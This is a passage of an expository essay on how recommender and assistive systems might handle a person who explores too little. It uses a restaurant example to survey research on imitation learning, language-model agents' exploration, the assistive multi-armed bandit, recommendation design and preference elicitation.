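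Delaney and colleagues' participants ended up undervaluing the fruits they had not tried. An observer who instead assumes that people's expectations about untried options are right on average can therefore be wrong, even when people's first guesses are unbiased.

If a system cannot draw on similar restaurants, other people with the same tastes or a reliable limit on the diner's losses, any guarantee about what she would like has to assume that she has tried each restaurant a minimum number of times. If she has not, watching her for longer will not help unless something changes what she tries.

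## Whether to copy, correct or help the person explore

A system that infers the diner may be exploring too little can still copy her choices. It can instead act on the preferences it predicts she would have if she had tried more, or help her explore and leave the choice to her.

Copying works well when the diner knows her options, but if she has never tried a restaurant she would prefer, a system that copies her will keep sending her to a worse one. Copying her can also produce bad advice for other people. With 3 visits left, she is right to stay at her usual restaurant, but a newcomer with 100 dinners ahead should not do the same. If an app recommends the usual restaurant because customers go there, and they follow the recommendation, their dinners look like further evidence that they prefer it, which reinforces the mistake.

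### Copying someone who already knows

The system could copy better-informed people. But people who already know which restaurant suits them go straight there, so a system that watches only them never sees anyone try different restaurants to find out which is best for them.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. An imitator learns from records of the expert's choices but does not know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. In the records, the opened box always holds the prize. If the imitator treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, it becomes certain that it has found the prize, although it is right only half the time.

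They then simulated a bandit problem with five options. The best option gives a reward 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert picks the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the imitator tries an option and gets no reward. The failure should cut the odds that this option is the best, relative to any other, to a third of what they were (0.25 ÷ 0.75). But the imitator treats its own pick as an expert's, and an expert is six times as likely to pick an option if it is the best (0.6 ÷ 0.1). Together, the two factors double the odds.

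In two of the three runs that Ortega and colleagues show, this imitator settled on a wrong option. The remedy is for it to treat its own choices as interventions, which are not evidence of which option is best, and to learn only from the payoffs. The imitator then follows Thompson sampling, and in all three runs shown it came to favour the best option. To train a system to behave this way, Ortega and colleagues have an expert say at each step what he would have done. They describe training it from recorded choices alone as an open problem.

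Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, study a student who imitates a teacher who can see more. In one example, a goal lies at one end of a corridor. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there. The student sees only nearby squares, and in half of the lessons the teacher goes left from the starting square, so the student learns to go left half the time. Weihs and colleagues prove that, in general, a perfect imitator's behaviour in any situation is the average of what the teacher does in all the situations that look the same to the student.

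If each end is ten squares away and the student can see one square ahead, it wanders at random for an average of 81 steps before it sees an end, and takes an average total of 91 steps to reach the goal. Walking in one direction and turning back if the goal isn't there takes an average of 19. The teacher never shows the student this method because he never needs to search.

One proposed solution is a training method in which the student imitates the teacher where it could predict the teacher's move, and learns from rewards elsewhere. On the tasks tested, this did better than imitation or reward learning alone. A restaurant app can't simply adopt the method, because it doesn't observe the reward, which is the diner's enjoyment.

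### How well language-model agents explore

Language models first learn by predicting text, mostly written by people, and developers increasingly use them as agents that make decisions. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test how well these models explore. The studies can't show that imitation causes the faults they find, since developers usually train the models further in other ways.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, gave language models two bandit tasks that people had already done. In Gershman's two-armed task, models that wrote out their reasoning before choosing explored much as people do, and some sought uncertain options (directed exploration) more than people did. The models and people all earned similar amounts. In a task where four options drifted in value over 300 choices, people did best. Reasoning brought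 some models closer to them, but the models still showed almost no directed exploration.

People favoured uncertain options in the drifting task, according to a model with a separate term for repeating the last choice. This makes it more likely that people seemed to avoid uncertainty in Witte and colleagues' restless bandit because they habitually repeated their last choice.

In Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, gathering evidence earned nothing in itself. One of four buttons showed red 90% of the time and the others 50%. After 2 to 15 presses, the player had to name the unusual button. The best possible strategy succeeds in 67.8% of games. The 46 people who finished succeeded in about 61%, and the best models did about as well. But every model chose its presses less well than people did, significantly so in all but one of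 the conditions tested. More reasoning reduced the loss from misjudging the evidence by 10.9 percentage points, and the loss from poorly chosen presses by only 3.0. (The best press here is the button that already looks most likely to be the unusual one, so the test measures skill in gathering evidence, not willingness to try the unfamiliar.)

The names of the options can also stop a model from exploring. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave three models a choice between three options. When the labels were random strings, two of the models did about as well as a standard exploration algorithm. When the worst option was labelled "Highest" and the best "Lowest", one of those two lost 71% to 90% of what it could have lost, compared with about 15% under random labels. The other lost only 17% to 27%. The study had only ten runs in each condition and no human participants.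 A restaurant's name might also sway a diner, though.

A model's stated plan to explore is weak evidence that it will. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) compared the intentions in a model's written reasoning with its choices. It found no reliable link on two of three measures of exploration, but a positive link on all three once the model had a tool that estimated uncertainty. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), training a small model to complete tasks reduced the share of an unfamiliar environment it covered from 28.5% to 18.8%. *Failing to Explore* (2026) reports that simple explore-then-exploit rules beat language models in several search tasks.

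Many of these tests used small or older models, and larger ones may do better. For now, a designer shouldn't assume that a language-model agent will make up for a diner's poor exploration.

### Acting on the preferences she would have

A system that corrects the diner would book a table at the new restaurant because it predicts that she would prefer it after enough visits. The case for correcting her is strongest when the system has good evidence she doesn't have, such as the experience of many people who share her tastes. People may also underrate what they have never tried, as Delaney and colleagues' participants did.

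But the system may be wrong about why she stays away. If it is because she has had two bad meals from the same chef, the booking will probably leave her worse off. If it is because she dislikes unknown odds, the designer has to decide whether to respect or override that dislike, and there is no settled view on whether disliking unknown odds is a mistake.

It is also unclear how much trying is enough. Suppose 80% of the new restaurant's meals are good. After one visit, one diner in five would have had a bad meal and would rather not return, but after fifty visits nearly all would want to keep going. The designer could choose a number of visits large enough for luck to average out, but eating somewhere fifty times may change what a person likes, in which case the system would have helped create the preference it used to justify the booking.

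A person may also have reason to refuse something new even if the system correctly predicts that she would like it. Someone who has never gambled may avoid it because she suspects she would enjoy it too much. Telling her that after ten visits to a casino she would love it gives her another reason to stay away. Her preferences after a trial do not automatically take priority over her current ones, particularly when the trial could change her.

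These objections are weaker for a dinner than for a career or a casino, because a bad dinner does little harm and she can go back to her usual place the next day. Even then, a system that books without asking loses the evidence that her refusal would have provided. Making the booking easy to cancel avoids much of this problem.

### The assistive bandit

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, study a system that can change what a person tries while she is still learning what she likes. They call the system a robot. In each round:

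1. The person asks for an option, based on everything she has tried so far.
2. The robot sees her request and decides which option she actually gets.
3. She experiences the result. The robot never sees it, and has to infer from her later requests how much she liked it.

If she already knows her preferences and only makes random slips, the robot can give her whatever she has requested most often. If she is still learning her preferences and chooses myopically, this approach can fail permanently. Chan and colleagues prove this for a case like the diner's, with one known option and one unknown. After a few unlucky results from the unknown option, she keeps asking for the known one and the robot keeps giving it to her, even if the other is better.

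A robot that sometimes explores on her behalf avoids this. It could send her to the new restaurant on evenings 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and otherwise give her what she requests most often. By evening 1,000 it would have sent her there ten times. Chan and colleagues prove that with a schedule like this, in which trials become rarer but never stop, the average loss shrinks to zero as long as she asks most often for whichever option has the best record so far. The robot can therefore make up for her failure to explore, but she has to let it overrule her, and the proof concerns the very long run.

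Someone who chooses badly alone can still help a robot choose well. A diner who follows win-stay lose-shift returns to a restaurant after every good meal and switches after every bad one. If one restaurant succeeds 60% of the time and the other 90%, she eats a fifth of her dinners at the worse one in the long run, and 84% of her meals are good. But the robot can infer from her requests exactly how each meal went, because she asks for the same restaurant after a good meal and the other after a bad one. It can then follow the best possible plan, as if it had observed the quality of each meal directly. A more sensible diner's requests reveal less, because after ten good meals she would go back even if the eleventh was bad.

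Chan and colleagues simulated a person making 50 choices among four options, each with an unknown success rate. They tested five ways the person might learn: picking the option with the best record but choosing at random a tenth of the time, win-stay lose-shift, Thompson sampling, the Gittins index, and an upper-credible-limit rule, which favours options that could plausibly be very good and adds some noise. They trained a robot for each, and one for a person who already knows the best option but sometimes chooses another by mistake. The table shows how many more successes the person had with the robot than without it.

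| How the person chooses | Robot has the right model of her | Robot assumes she already knows the best option |
|---|---|---|
| Best record, with random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.50 |

With the right model of how the person learns, the robot helped everyone except the person using the Gittins index, who was already close to optimal. (A perfect robot would have copied her and lost nothing, but the training method only approximates one.) With the robot's help, the win-stay lose-shift person had 3.5 fewer successes than if she had always chosen the best option, almost matching the best unassisted person's shortfall of 3.2. When the robot assumed that people already knew what they liked, it made four of the five worse off. The robot trained for the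 "best record" person helped all four less-than-optimal learners, so a roughly right model of learning can be enough.

Across a wider set of simulated people, the robot did better when the person's early requests revealed more about which option was best (the correlation between that information and the remaining loss was −0.82). Real people probably reveal much less than someone who follows win-stay lose-shift, always switching after a failure and never after a success. Hudja and Woods's participants switched after roughly 30% of failures and 8% of successes. If good and bad meals are equally likely, one choice made at those rates carries about 0.06 bits of information about the last meal, compared with 1 bit under win-stay lose-shift. A robot would need many more dinners to learn as much from real people.

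Chan and colleagues did not test real people. Their results are also about assisting the person, not recovering her reward function, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021) extends the approach to people who dislike risk.

### Information, and who goes first

Telling the diner how someone else's meal went is gentler than overruling her. Suppose she is open-minded, has 9 visits left, and hears about one meal eaten by a friend who shares her tastes. A good report raises her estimate to 2/3, so she goes, even if she ignores the value of information. After a bad report she stays where she is. If she plans well afterwards, the report is worth about 0.47 of a good meal to her, compared with 0.31 for going to find out herself, and she loses nothing if the news is bad.

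Somebody still has to eat there first, and that person may be exploring mainly for others. Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"*, study how a planner could persuade people to explore for others. People arrive one at a time and choose once each. They don't see what happened to those before them, but the planner does. If the planner publishes every result, each person picks what looks best for her, and perhaps nobody tries the alternative. The planner can get people to explore more by giving them only a recommendation, without the reason.

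A version with the two restaurants shows how this works. An app has seen one meal at the new place. Customers know this, but not whether the meal was good. Each will eat out once, and wants the restaurant more likely to please her. The app recommends the new place whenever the meal was good, and a quarter of the time when it was bad. A customer who receives the recommendation then expects

(½ × ⅔ + ½ × ¼ × ⅓) ÷ (½ + ½ × ¼) = 0.6

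from the new restaurant, the same as from the old one, so she is willing to go. If the app recommended it any more often after a bad meal, she would do better to ignore it.

One in five of these recommendations follows a bad meal. The customers who receive them expect a 0.6 chance of a good meal but should expect 0.333, and would stay away if they had the app's information. The app sends them because their visits will benefit others. After a bad first meal, a single diner with 9 visits left is right not to return, but for an app with 10,000 customers still to come, learning the restaurant's exact success rate would be worth about 213 good meals.

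Customers who follow the app do no worse on average than if they ignored it, and later customers do better. But this works only because the app hides its reason, and customers can't check how often it recommends the new place after a bad meal. If the new restaurant paid a commission, the app could gain by recommending it more often, and each recommendation would look the same to customers. A system that suggests a trial for the diner's own benefit can tell her exactly why.

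### Questions worth their cost

A system can also ask the person about their preferences. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, takes into account the time and effort the person needs to answer. A question is worth asking if the expected improvement in the system's decision outweighs that time and effort. This is the same value-of-information calculation as before, applied to the system's exploration instead of the person's.

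One of his standard questions is whether the person would prefer some outcome for certain or a gamble between the best and worst outcomes at stated odds. Her answer puts a limit on how much she values the outcome. For a restaurant she has never visited, she can report only what she expects, but her expectation is the information the system needs here.

The system that allowed for both kinds of planner gave a 66% probability of pessimism after one evening at the old restaurant. The diner now has 9 visits left. We assume that each diner's expectation is well founded, that she follows a suggestion once and then chooses for herself, and that a question bothers her as much as losing 0.02 of a good meal.

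If she is a pessimist, a visit loses her 0.35. If she is open-minded and ignores information, she gives up 0.1 on the first visit but gains about 0.40 later, because half the time a good meal leads her to return. The net gain is 0.30. (There is also a 2% chance that she is open-minded, plans well and stayed by mistake. She would go tomorrow anyway, so help gains her nothing.)

| What the system does | Pessimist (66%) | Open-minded, ignores information (33%) | Average |
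|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Suggests one visit | −0.35 | +0.30 | −0.13 |
| Asks what she expects, then suggests a visit only if she is open-minded | −0.02 | +0.28 | +0.08 |

Asking is best, and would be worthwhile with any penalty below 0.10. Suggesting a visit without asking is worse than saying nothing, and would be better only if the probability that the diner is pessimistic were below about 47%. The answers also have to be fairly reliable, because asking would no longer justify its penalty of 0.02 if more than about 24% of diners of each kind gave the other kind's answer.

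The result depends on the system's model of how people explore. If it assumes that everyone explores optimally, it will never ask the question, because in its model any open-minded diner will soon try the new place without help. If it assumes that everyone ignores information, it puts the chance that the diner is pessimistic at one half and values the same question at 0.15. A system with the wrong model of exploration may never ask the question that would reveal its mistake.

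If the pessimism is unfounded and new restaurants are as varied as the open-minded diner thinks, suggesting a visit gains 0.03 on average, which is still less than asking gains. One visit helps a pessimist only a little, because she would need four good meals in a row before she expected more from the new place than from the old. Reports from people with similar tastes would help her more.

Boutilier warns against considering questions one at a time. Suppose the new restaurant cooks everything in peanut oil, which half of all diners can't eat, and those diners find out only at the table and lose the whole dinner. Knowing that a diner is open-minded is no longer enough to justify suggesting a visit, since the risk of a wasted dinner outweighs the gain. Knowing only that she can eat peanuts isn't enough either, because she is probably a pessimist. Neither answer alone would change what the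 system does, so a system that looks one question ahead assigns both questions a value of zero and neither asks nor suggests anything. If the system instead asks what she expects, and then asks about peanuts only if she is open-minded, the questions impose an average burden of 0.027 and produce a gain of 0.05.

A suggestion could also serve as a question if it comes with a reason and she is free to refuse. The system might tell her that she has nine dinners left and that one visit would show whether the new place deserves more of them. A diner who is pessimistic because she knows the chef can say so. An open-minded diner who had never thought about the later dinners now has a reason to go, if the explanation leads her to give them some weight.
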